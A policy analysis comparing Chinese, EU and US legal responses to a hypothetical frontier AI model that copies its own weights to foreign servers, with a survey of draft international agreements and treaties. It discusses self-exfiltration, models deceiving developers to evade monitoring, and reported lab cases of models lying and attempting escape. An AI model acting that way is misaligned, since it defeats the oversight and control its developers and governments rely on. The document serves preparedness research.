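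On Saturday morning this is an AI incident, and the company may be able to end it by getting the cloud provider to close an account. If the copy has already moved elsewhere, the incident could become an AI crisis within days. The law is poorly suited to such a case, because duties to report AI incidents often begin when a company puts a product on the market or when someone suffers harm, and neither has happened here. The government that supervises the company also has no direct power over the servers.

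### Where AI fits in China's emergency plan

China has the most complete emergency system of the three, but less of it concerns AI than foreign accounts sometimes suggest. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a National Emergency Response Plan to replace one from 2005. The plan lists AI security with earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster, according to *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors.

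China's national emergency plan, as published in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order. AI is not among the examples it gives for these categories. The plan mentions AI security once, at the end of a long list of things officials should monitor, which also includes the weather, animal diseases and unusual movements in financial markets.

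The plan could still cover an escaped model, because its accidents category includes cybersecurity and data security incidents, and officials could easily treat the unauthorised copying of a model as one of these. The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is also the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, would then coordinate the response.

More specific guidance came in September 2025 from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It had consulted on a draft the previous December and adopted the final guidelines on 15 September, according to Digital Policy Alert. They tell providers of generative AI services how to handle security incidents in four phases:

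- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

The phases come from China's general emergency law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), which also grades most emergencies as ordinary, relatively major, major or particularly major. The AI guidelines also have four severity levels. A provider determines the level partly by how important the affected service and its data are and how serious the business losses are, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

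The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and breaches of content rules. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the guidelines also cover tampering with models and hidden backdoors, although Trivium China's headline, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), emphasises content. The guidelines recommend automatic monitoring of users' prompts and the model's answers.

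All of this assumes a service with users. An unreleased model has no customers to monitor and no sales to lose, so its escape could receive a low grade even though its weights may be the company's most valuable data. China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also targets services for the public and requires a security assessment before release. The company's own security team would therefore be most likely to notice the escape.

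### Reporting within hours

Chinese law sets much shorter reporting deadlines than European or American law. Since 1 November 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents under rules translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. In the scenario, an ordinary company that discovered the transfer at eight would have to tell the provincial cyberspace office by noon. If the incident was major or particularly major, that office would have to tell the national regulator by one o'clock.

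The deadlines are even shorter if the incident affects critical information infrastructure, such as the computers that run a power grid. The company has one hour to tell the police and the authority responsible for that infrastructure. That authority must pass on reports of major incidents within half an hour. The regulator says in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025) that companies can report by telephone hotline, website, email, fax or the messaging service WeChat.

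If the company does not yet know the cause, its initial report can describe just what happened and what it has done, and it can send the rest within 24 hours. It must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Penalties are heavier if late or false reporting leads to serious harm. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may avoid punishment.

But the escape might not trigger the duty. The rules define an incident as an event that harms a network, a system or its data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Companies have to report only incidents that are at least "relatively major", and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of an incident involving the personal information of more than a million citizens. A company could argue on Saturday morning that it did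 not have to report a copied file because the copying had harmed nobody.

The national plan partly fills this gap by requiring an immediate report of any event that might develop into a major or particularly major emergency, whatever its current grade. The rule is sensible for AI because the early signs of a disaster may look trivial. It still depends on someone at the company recognising what the copy could become.

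### Who gives the orders in China, and when they end

In China, the provincial Party committee and government would normally direct the first response to a major emergency. If they could not cope, the national leadership could create a central command with members from ministries, the armed forces and local governments. Under the plan, officials should decisively raise the level of response for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. British planners, by contrast, left such events off their risk register.

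When an emergency is imminent, officials may close off areas and suspend business, production and transport where the law allows. During the response, they may also requisition property. These powers are probably broad enough to shut down a data centre in China, although the plan leaves the details to more specialised plans. They would not extend to servers abroad. Chinese officials could make the company hand over its records and stop paying the cloud provider, but they would need the provider or its government to switch off the copy.

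Once the threat is under control, the body that started the response declares it over. The plan sets no time limit and gives courts and the legislature no role in this decision. After the worst emergencies, a State Council team or a ministry with the leadership's authority investigates the causes and reports to the leadership.

Chinese regulators acted quickly in a milder domestic case in early 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out computer tasks by itself, had spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cybersecurity response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. However, the state controls these organisations and the software was already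 in public use, so the case is little guide to how quickly regulators could act on an unreleased model in a private company.

### Proposals that are not yet Chinese law

Zhang and colleagues want China to adopt rules that would take effect before an emergency, mainly by making frontier safety policies compulsory. In such a policy, a developer lists dangerous capabilities, says how it will test for them and commits to the safeguards it will add if a model reaches each capability threshold. For example, it might promise to protect a model's weights much more strongly once the model can carry out cyberattacks without help. The researchers compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

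The government could enforce the idea through its existing register of generative AI services, by requiring a company to show its safety policy and pass tests for catastrophic risks before registering a model. There is some precedent for this. In a February 2024 draft of its safety requirements, TC260 told providers to watch for long-term risks such as AI that replicates itself or helps to make biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues also suggest measures across the four phases. Before any emergency, developers would set up a dedicated channel for reporting incidents to the government. Cloud companies and the authorities would look for signs that a model was spreading without permission, and cloud companies could then cut off its access to hardware. After an incident, developers, cloud companies and government agencies would rehearse it in regular tabletop exercises.

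The register would do little in this scenario, because a company registers a model only when it wants to offer it to the public, and this model escaped before that. A safety policy would help only if it applied from the beginning of development. Monitoring by cloud companies would be more useful, but the servers are in another country, which would need the same monitoring system.

Zhang and colleagues have a better argument against relying on promises. Three Chinese companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but by December 2025 none had. Western companies have not been wholly reliable either. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. China's legislature could make such policies binding but has not yet passed a general law on AI.

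### The European Union's deadline for escaped models

European rules come closest to mentioning a model's escape by name. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, so the Commission's AI Office might already know that the escaped model exists.

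Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets fixed deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code counts the "self-exfiltration" of a model's weights, which happened on Friday night, as such a breach. A company that had signed the Code would have until Thursday to report it.

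Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Act defines a serious incident more narrowly than the Code does. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under that definition, a company could claim it had nothing to report until the copy did some damage.

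The company might also argue that the Act does not yet apply to the model, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess the risks that arise from a model's development and to protect it against theft, which would make little sense if the duties began only at release. The Commission interprets the Act more broadly in its July 2025 guidelines, counting a model's life from the start of its main training run. This seems the better reading, though the EU's courts would make the final decision.

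### Does Article 73 apply?

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but accounts conflict on whether it applies now. The Act defines high-risk systems by their use, such as choosing between job applicants. Providers must normally report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred within 15 days, or within ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

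The article belongs to Chapter IX of the Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

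Both accounts are partly right. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III but not Article 73, which formally applies. However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the test for which systems are high-risk is in Chapter III. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus postponed that test too. Under that wording, Article 73 applies to no systems before December 2027.

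The answer for the escaped model would be the same in any year. Zhang and colleagues note that Article 73 is part of the Act's rules on how people use a system, which are separate from its rules on the size and capability of models. The developer's duty to report comes from Article 55, which the Omnibus did not postpone.

### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself, including by accessing the source code. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask it to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

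These powers suit a dispute with a company better than an emergency. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. The company normally has at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect, although the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. Withdrawing the model from the market would achieve nothing because it was never on the market. The most useful order would require the company to reduce the risk, for instance by helping the cloud provider identify the copy, but the Commission has to evaluate the model before it can give that order.

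The Act sets no expiry date for such measures. The Commission can accept binding commitments from the company and close the case, and the company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

No EU body has a general power to make a data centre disconnect a customer. Police powers and national security belong to the member states, so the developer's home government would have to lead on anything beyond supervising the company. The country that holds the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, can call the governments together under the EU's crisis arrangements, but these only coordinate what the governments decide to do. If the servers were inside the EU, the cloud provider would have to warn the national authorities within 24 hours of a significant cyber incident, which generally means one that has caused, or could cause, serious disruption, loss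 or damage.

### State reporting laws in the United States

In the United States, state laws set the clearest duties. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not the developer has released them. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The law covers internal use, the stage at which the escape happens, more plainly than the Chinese or European rules do.

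The reporting duty is weaker. A developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

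The escape would still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hidden transfer on Friday night might well meet that test. If the model had copied itself openly through a badly configured account, the company might not have to report it. As with the nuclear notification convention, the party with the most to lose first judges whether the duty applies.

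New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The bill the legislature first passed in June 2025 named the "escape" of model weights as a possible safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments, and Zhang and colleagues describe the final text as nearly identical to California's. Repeat offenders face fines of up to $3 million in New York, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

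Neither law was written to stop a model that has already escaped its developer's control. Senate Bill 53 gives Californian companies 15 days to report a catastrophe, or 24 hours in urgent cases. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to order a shutdown, but the governor can declare a state of emergency, for which state law names cyberterrorism as one possible cause. An April 2026 column in The Progressive therefore overstates the problem when it complains about the 15-day limit and claims that no government body can do anything afterwards. A stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models completely, but only for copies under their control.

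The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. It issued an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025 and a policy framework in March 2026 that urged Congress to pass such an override. Zhang and colleagues think the state laws are generally safe unless Congress acts.

### Federal powers

The US federal government used to know more about what AI developers were doing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their training of very powerful models, the results of safety tests and how they protected the models' weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 study by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, examined how the government could detect and respond to three AI threats, including a model escaping human control.

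President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses AI emergencies mainly through cybersecurity. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the American AI security institute, to work with industry so that incident response teams have standards and equipment suited to AI. It also calls for changes to the government's cyber incident manuals so that security officers consult their agency's AI officials, and it encourages agencies and companies to share information about weaknesses in AI systems. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft that applies its voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. The plan itself did not create a duty to report an escaped model or a power to stop one.

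Without a lead agency for AI, US officials would probably use the arrangements for cyberattacks. A 2016 presidential directive puts the FBI in charge of investigating and disrupting a significant cyberattack, while the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims protect their systems. This division would be awkward in an AI emergency because the AI company is both the victim and the source of the danger.

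With a judge's warrant, the FBI can remotely enter computers in the United States and remove malicious software. In January 2025 it used this method to delete a Chinese hacking program from about 4,200 American machines. The same method might work against copies of an AI model, but agents would need evidence of a crime and would have to know which machines to search. A judge can limit how long the warrant lasts, and an American warrant does not authorise a search of servers in another country without that country's cooperation.

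After declaring a national emergency, the US president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if the threat comes largely from abroad. It is doubtful whether this covers an American model running on foreign servers, but the threat of sanctions would still give a foreign cloud provider a strong reason to cooperate. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communications facilities within American jurisdiction in war or under threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends to the internet, and closing or taking over a facility would be a crude way to stop a single customer of a data centre.

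A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Renewal is usually routine, and the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Congress can end an emergency earlier, but overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require frontier developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The tests could reveal dangerous tendencies in a model. But like the Chinese register, the programme would check models as they approach public release, so a model could escape before anyone outside the company had tested it.

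### The answers side by side

| Question | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would probably detect the escape? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Whom must it tell? | The provincial cyberspace office, or the police and the responsible authority for critical infrastructure | The AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York from January 2027 |
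| How fast? | Four hours, or one for critical infrastructure | Five days under the Code; otherwise "without undue delay" | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; 72 hours in New York |
| How could it avoid reporting? | By arguing that the incident is not yet serious enough | By staying outside the Code and arguing that there is no serious harm | By arguing that there is no injury and no dangerous deception |
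| Who leads? | The cyberspace authorities, then a central command if necessary | The AI Office for the company, national governments for the rest | The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, by analogy with cyberattacks |
| What can it order? | Suspension of business and requisition of property | Information, testing and risk reduction, backed by fines | Removal of copies under a warrant; sanctions after an emergency declaration |
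| When does the order end? | When the body that started the response ends it | No fixed date; the Commission may accept commitments | When the warrant expires, or after a year unless the president renews the emergency |

Even under the Chinese deadlines, which look the most impressive, a report after four hours is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Authorities in China, the European Union and the United States cannot simply order a foreign cloud provider to switch off a customer. In a 2025 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, Somani and colleagues developed procedures for detecting a loss of control, alerting the right people and containing the model. Such procedures would need to work across borders.

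International police cooperation can help to some extent. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day, mainly to help preserve and collect evidence. The United States and most EU countries are members, but China is not. The system is also poorly suited to an escaped model, because it was designed for criminal investigations and there may be no human suspect.

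### Proposals for Australia and Canada

The country that hosts the servers has the most direct power over the copy, but it may have no frontier developer of its own. Australia could be in this position. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government promised to handle AI incidents within its general crisis management framework, which assigns a minister, a coordinating department and a national plan to each listed type of hazard but does not list AI.

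Grundy and Sadler expect officials to fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, which Australia defines as events that affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. That definition would not cover a chatbot coaching someone in making a biological weapon, because nobody would have broken into a system and every system would still be working. They want the Australian government to treat AI as a separate hazard and write a plan for it. Before an emergency, officials would agree who can authorise measures such as restricting a model or isolating a system, and would get to know the AI companies and data centre operators.

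Their most relevant proposal for the escaped model is that Australia's critical infrastructure law should clearly cover providers of advanced AI computing, with its emergency assistance provisions applying to them where relevant. The government would then know which companies to call and what it could ask of them. Grundy and Sadler also want direct lines to other governments, above all the United States, because the model and the company behind it would often be foreign. If AI had a separate emergency plan, officials might lose time deciding which plan applied, since an event could involve both hacking and AI. Making AI a category within the existing framework, as Grundy and Sadler suggest, reduces this risk.

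The main Canadian proposal focuses more on diplomacy than on the first hours of an emergency. In *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, a white paper for the non-profit group AIGS Canada, Tessari L'Allié (2025) uses "crisis" for a series of upheavals that smarter-than-human AI might cause, including mass unemployment, falling tax revenue and war. He believes no country can protect itself alone and that every responsible course requires a global deal. He argues that Canada could help broker one because it has respected AI researchers and a good reputation abroad but is unlikely to be the first to build smarter-than-human AI.

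He recommends that Canada host talks, draft treaty proposals, hire more experts, strengthen the cyber defences of its critical infrastructure and prepare its tax system for a fall in income from employment. In October 2025 he warned that there might be less than 18 months to put global solutions in place, which is near the early end of a very wide range of expert opinion. Most of the measures would also be useful if there were more time. But in his list of tools for governments, he does not specify who in Canada would answer a weekend call about an escaped model, or who could order a Canadian data centre to disconnect it.

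## International agreements drafted before a crisis

A government that cannot order a foreign data centre to disconnect a customer has to ask another government to do it. An agreement drafted beforehand is meant to settle who decides, who pays and what each government has to disclose, so that the two do not have to negotiate these terms during the emergency.

### A fixed core with optional modules

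Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for a ready-made agreement. Governments should settle its core in advance, including its scope, the main duties, the technical terms and an outline of how to deal with members that break the rules. The rest should come in modules, so that governments can pick the parts that suit the crisis. Existing bodies should do as much of the enforcement as possible.

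Suppose the core of a draft agreement obliges members to warn each other of serious AI failures, keep a contact point on call and admit a joint technical team. One module covers bank payments, with the Financial Stability Board coordinating, and another covers pathogens, with the World Health Organization coordinating. If an AI failure stopped payments in thirty countries, governments would adopt the core and the banking module and leave the pathogen module for later.

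Governments would agree on "red lines", which are types or levels of AI risk that they declare unacceptable, and crossing one would trigger a procedure. For example, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could activate a duty to report the threat. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025.

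International organisations could prepare some procedures without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to financial shocks that involve AI. The UN's technology office could write a protocol for AI incidents that cross borders.

To make early talks easier, Wilkinson and colleagues would postpone the hard questions about enforcement, cost and national sovereignty until governments decide whether to adopt the text. This is a weakness, because those questions are the most likely to stop governments from adopting it. Members of the World Health Organization postponed the most disputed annex of their Pandemic Agreement in the same way, and more than a year later no country could sign the agreement.

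### The Kigali Amendment

The main example in the Chatham House paper is the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, in which governments agreed to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Manufacturers had put these gases in refrigerators and air conditioners to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. HFCs do not harm ozone, but many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The amendment added them to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a US-led draft that was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, and say the draft sped up the agreement.

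Micronesia and Mauritius, two small island states, were the first to propose an amendment on HFCs, in the spring of 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own that September and revised versions in the following years. India, China, Brazil and several Gulf states resisted. They argued that HFCs belonged in the climate negotiations, and they worried about the price of substitutes, many of which Western companies had patented.

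The opposition weakened gradually. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to work together on HFCs. India put forward its own proposal in 2015, and that November the protocol's members agreed to negotiate an amendment the following year. In September 2016 donor governments and foundations offered $80 million to help poorer countries that acted early. The members adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, three weeks later.

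Rich countries have to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, three years later than the North American draft had proposed. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states won a later schedule that ends in 2047.

Governments adopted the amendment without a crisis, after the main opponents had obtained terms they could accept and companies had substitutes to sell. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 had alarmed governments before they signed the original protocol, but nothing between 2009 and 2016 resembled the sudden, harmful event in Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

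The case does support two parts of the proposal. A draft gave negotiators something to bargain over for seven years, and the Montreal Protocol already had a fund for poorer countries' costs, regular reporting and a procedure for members that missed their targets. But the case doesn't show whether a crisis speeds up adoption, and the nuclear conventions of 1986 are a better example for that question.

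### WannaCry and the norms that already existed

Unlike the Kigali Amendment, the WannaCry attack of May 2017 was a sudden shock, yet it led to few international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues blame this on a lack of preparation.

However, governments did have a text, the voluntary norms for cyberspace that a UN group of government experts had agreed on in 2015. One of them says that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. A successor group was at work when WannaCry struck, but it broke up about six weeks later, in June 2017, because its members could not agree on how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyberattacks. UN members later reaffirmed the 2015 norms and discussed until 2025 how to put them into practice, but the norms are still voluntary.

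The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 did not lead to binding international rules on the use of software flaws, and conflicting interests explain this better than a lack of preparation. The attackers, whom several governments later linked to North Korea, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software that the US National Security Agency had reportedly kept secret for its own operations. Strict rules on such flaws would have restricted the major powers as well as the attackers.

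The damage was also avoidable. Microsoft had released a free patch in March 2017, two months before the attack, but many organisations, including parts of the National Health Service, had not installed it. Political leaders could reasonably treat the attack as a failure to update computers, which each country could fix on its own.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that responses to narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate than responses to broad ones, because experts can handle them informally. That is probably true, but new rules may be harder to agree on after a narrow crisis, because heads of government have little reason to make concessions if experts resolve it within a day.

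### Deciding when an agreement applies

If an agreement is vague about when it applies, governments could argue over that while the harm spreads. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An official works through them in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" (countries have to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) or "discard" (no international response is necessary).

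The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases. In one, thousands of people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour.

| Criterion | Question | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI contribute to the harm? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Do the rules exclude this field, as some exclude military uses? | No |
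| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | No |
| 4. Pattern | Do other recent incidents have the same root cause? | Yes, so assess the images together |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at least 4 on a five-point scale? | Yes, taken together |
| 6. Spread | Do countries have to coordinate to contain it? | Yes |
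| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Probably, because copies stay in circulation |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? | Not needed, because the harm occurred |

Gomez and colleagues classified the case as "escalate" and explained their answers on immediate escalation, pattern and harm. The other answers here follow from the facts of the case. The classification depended on the pattern criterion. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity and not be escalated, but the researchers scored the millions of images together at 4 or 5.

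However, they also report that the case reached only level 3 when they applied the numerical descriptions in their severity scale. It reached that level in several categories at once, but the scale has no way to add categories together. A government that wanted to avoid escalation could point to the lower score.

The escaped model in the previous section is easier to classify. A leak of the weights meets the third criterion, so the result would be "escalate" on Saturday morning, before the copy had harmed anyone. Gomez and colleagues took the idea of escalating before harm occurs from the International Health Regulations, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, which mostly require harm to have occurred.

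Under the International Health Regulations, a country must report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Intent was deliberately left out of the rules, and officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. Leaving it out would be especially useful in an AI treaty, because governments could start the procedure without first agreeing on whom to blame.

A trigger also has to be something officials can measure. The AI Act counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, but a developer cannot easily detect such a breach from its data. California sets a clear threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but this leaves out much serious harm. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms fall in between, with thresholds that include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and effects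 in two member states.

Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this harm counted as a trigger, the trigger would always be met, but excluding it would leave out half a million people. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal level and responding to an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud. Companies would first have to agree on definitions and collect comparable data, which they do not yet do.

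Five of the ten cases were rated "escalate". That rate would be acceptable if escalation required governments to inform and consult each other, but far too high if it shut down models or data centres. An agreement would therefore need a second, stricter trigger for shutdowns. Ten cases are also a small test, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently.

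An agreement must also specify who decides whether the criteria for starting its emergency procedure have been met. Developers usually see the danger first and have the least reason to report it. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident leaves the decision to the state that had the accident. An AI agreement could instead let any member start the procedure, or give that power to a technical body that also receives reports from whistleblowers.

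### Two draft treaties

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with comments and precedents. A simpler text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has a similar aim. Both borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

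| | MIRI draft | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Limits on training, chips and research | A limit on the computing power used to develop a system |
| Verification | Monitored data centres, tracking of chips, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Protection for whistleblowers, with an agency to follow |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action | Mainly a task for the future agency |
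| Readiness | Full articles, but unfinished annexes and provisional numbers | A main rule, with negotiations on the agency still to come |

Under the 2023 text, members would also develop and test emergency response plans, so it could be somewhat useful in a crisis even before the agency existed. The MIRI draft would do much more but be much harder to accept.

Under the MIRI draft, developers could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. The EU presumes systemic risk only at ten times the draft's 10²⁴ limit, and developers had trained about 30 models above the EU's level by 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility.

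Limits on computing power would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, barely enough to require monitoring. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well, while allowing work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

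The same trend can make a ready-made agreement out of date before a crisis comes. A limit that seemed cautious in November 2025 allows a more capable model every year. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft addresses this by letting a new technical body change the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change them alone for up to thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

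Verification is the hardest part politically. To carry out a monitored training run, a company would have to report its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to its training processes, and American companies are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Better technology might make this easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that effective verification could help bring about agreements, but also lists a lack of political will among the obstacles. Governments could develop verification methods now without committing to a treaty.

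A member that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection at short notice, and the accused state would have five days to answer an inquiry. The Executive Council could then call for sanctions. The draft permits narrow attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence if other measures fail or in an emergency. The council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but it decides unanimously, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

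Leaving the agreement would take twelve months, during which the other members could make sure the departing state could not build superintelligence. The restrictions would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the START nuclear arms treaty of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent. START expired after 15 years unless the parties extended it, and they could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests. Governments deciding in a hurry would probably find START's terms easier to accept.

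Neither draft is ready for signature. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, expect governments to divide the subject among several agreements, and say that the political will does not yet exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of a book by two MIRI researchers, adds that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Even with many policymakers and experts in international law, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years.

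By Chatham House's standards, the MIRI draft has a clear core and adjustable details, but it relies on a new organisation. Its early stages are closer to what governments could adopt in a crisis. MIRI suggests starting with secure communication between senior officials, advance notice of major training runs and domestic tracking of AI chips. Each could be a separate module, and none would require a government to stop its companies from training new models.

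### Will there be a warning shot?

A ready-made agreement is useful only if something leads governments to adopt it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write that a "clear warning shot may never come". They believe an AI system capable of killing everyone would be too competent to make a clumsy attempt that people could stop.

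Weaker AI systems give signs of danger, but each sign may be only slightly worse than the last, and people get used to them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the world responded with "a collective shrug". They expect more capable attempts to attract little attention until one succeeds, and "by then it will be too late."

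Even a disaster that came in time could lead governments to respond badly. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies replying that "it's imperative that you let us rush ahead" to build a system that can defend against pandemics. A government could use similar reasoning about a rival country to justify speeding up its own programme. Scientists still dispute whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have ended research that makes viruses more dangerous. Much of that research continued, and the subject became more politicised.

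The usual reply is that preparation can influence how people interpret an ambiguous event. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Iraq, whose government they describe as largely unrelated to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States overthrew that government after the attacks because some officials already wanted to and saw an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if people in several governments were ready. They answer the question in their title with "Maybe. If we wish to make use of them, we must prepare now." They agree with Wilkinson and colleagues about preparing, but they want governments to halt frontier development without waiting for a disaster.

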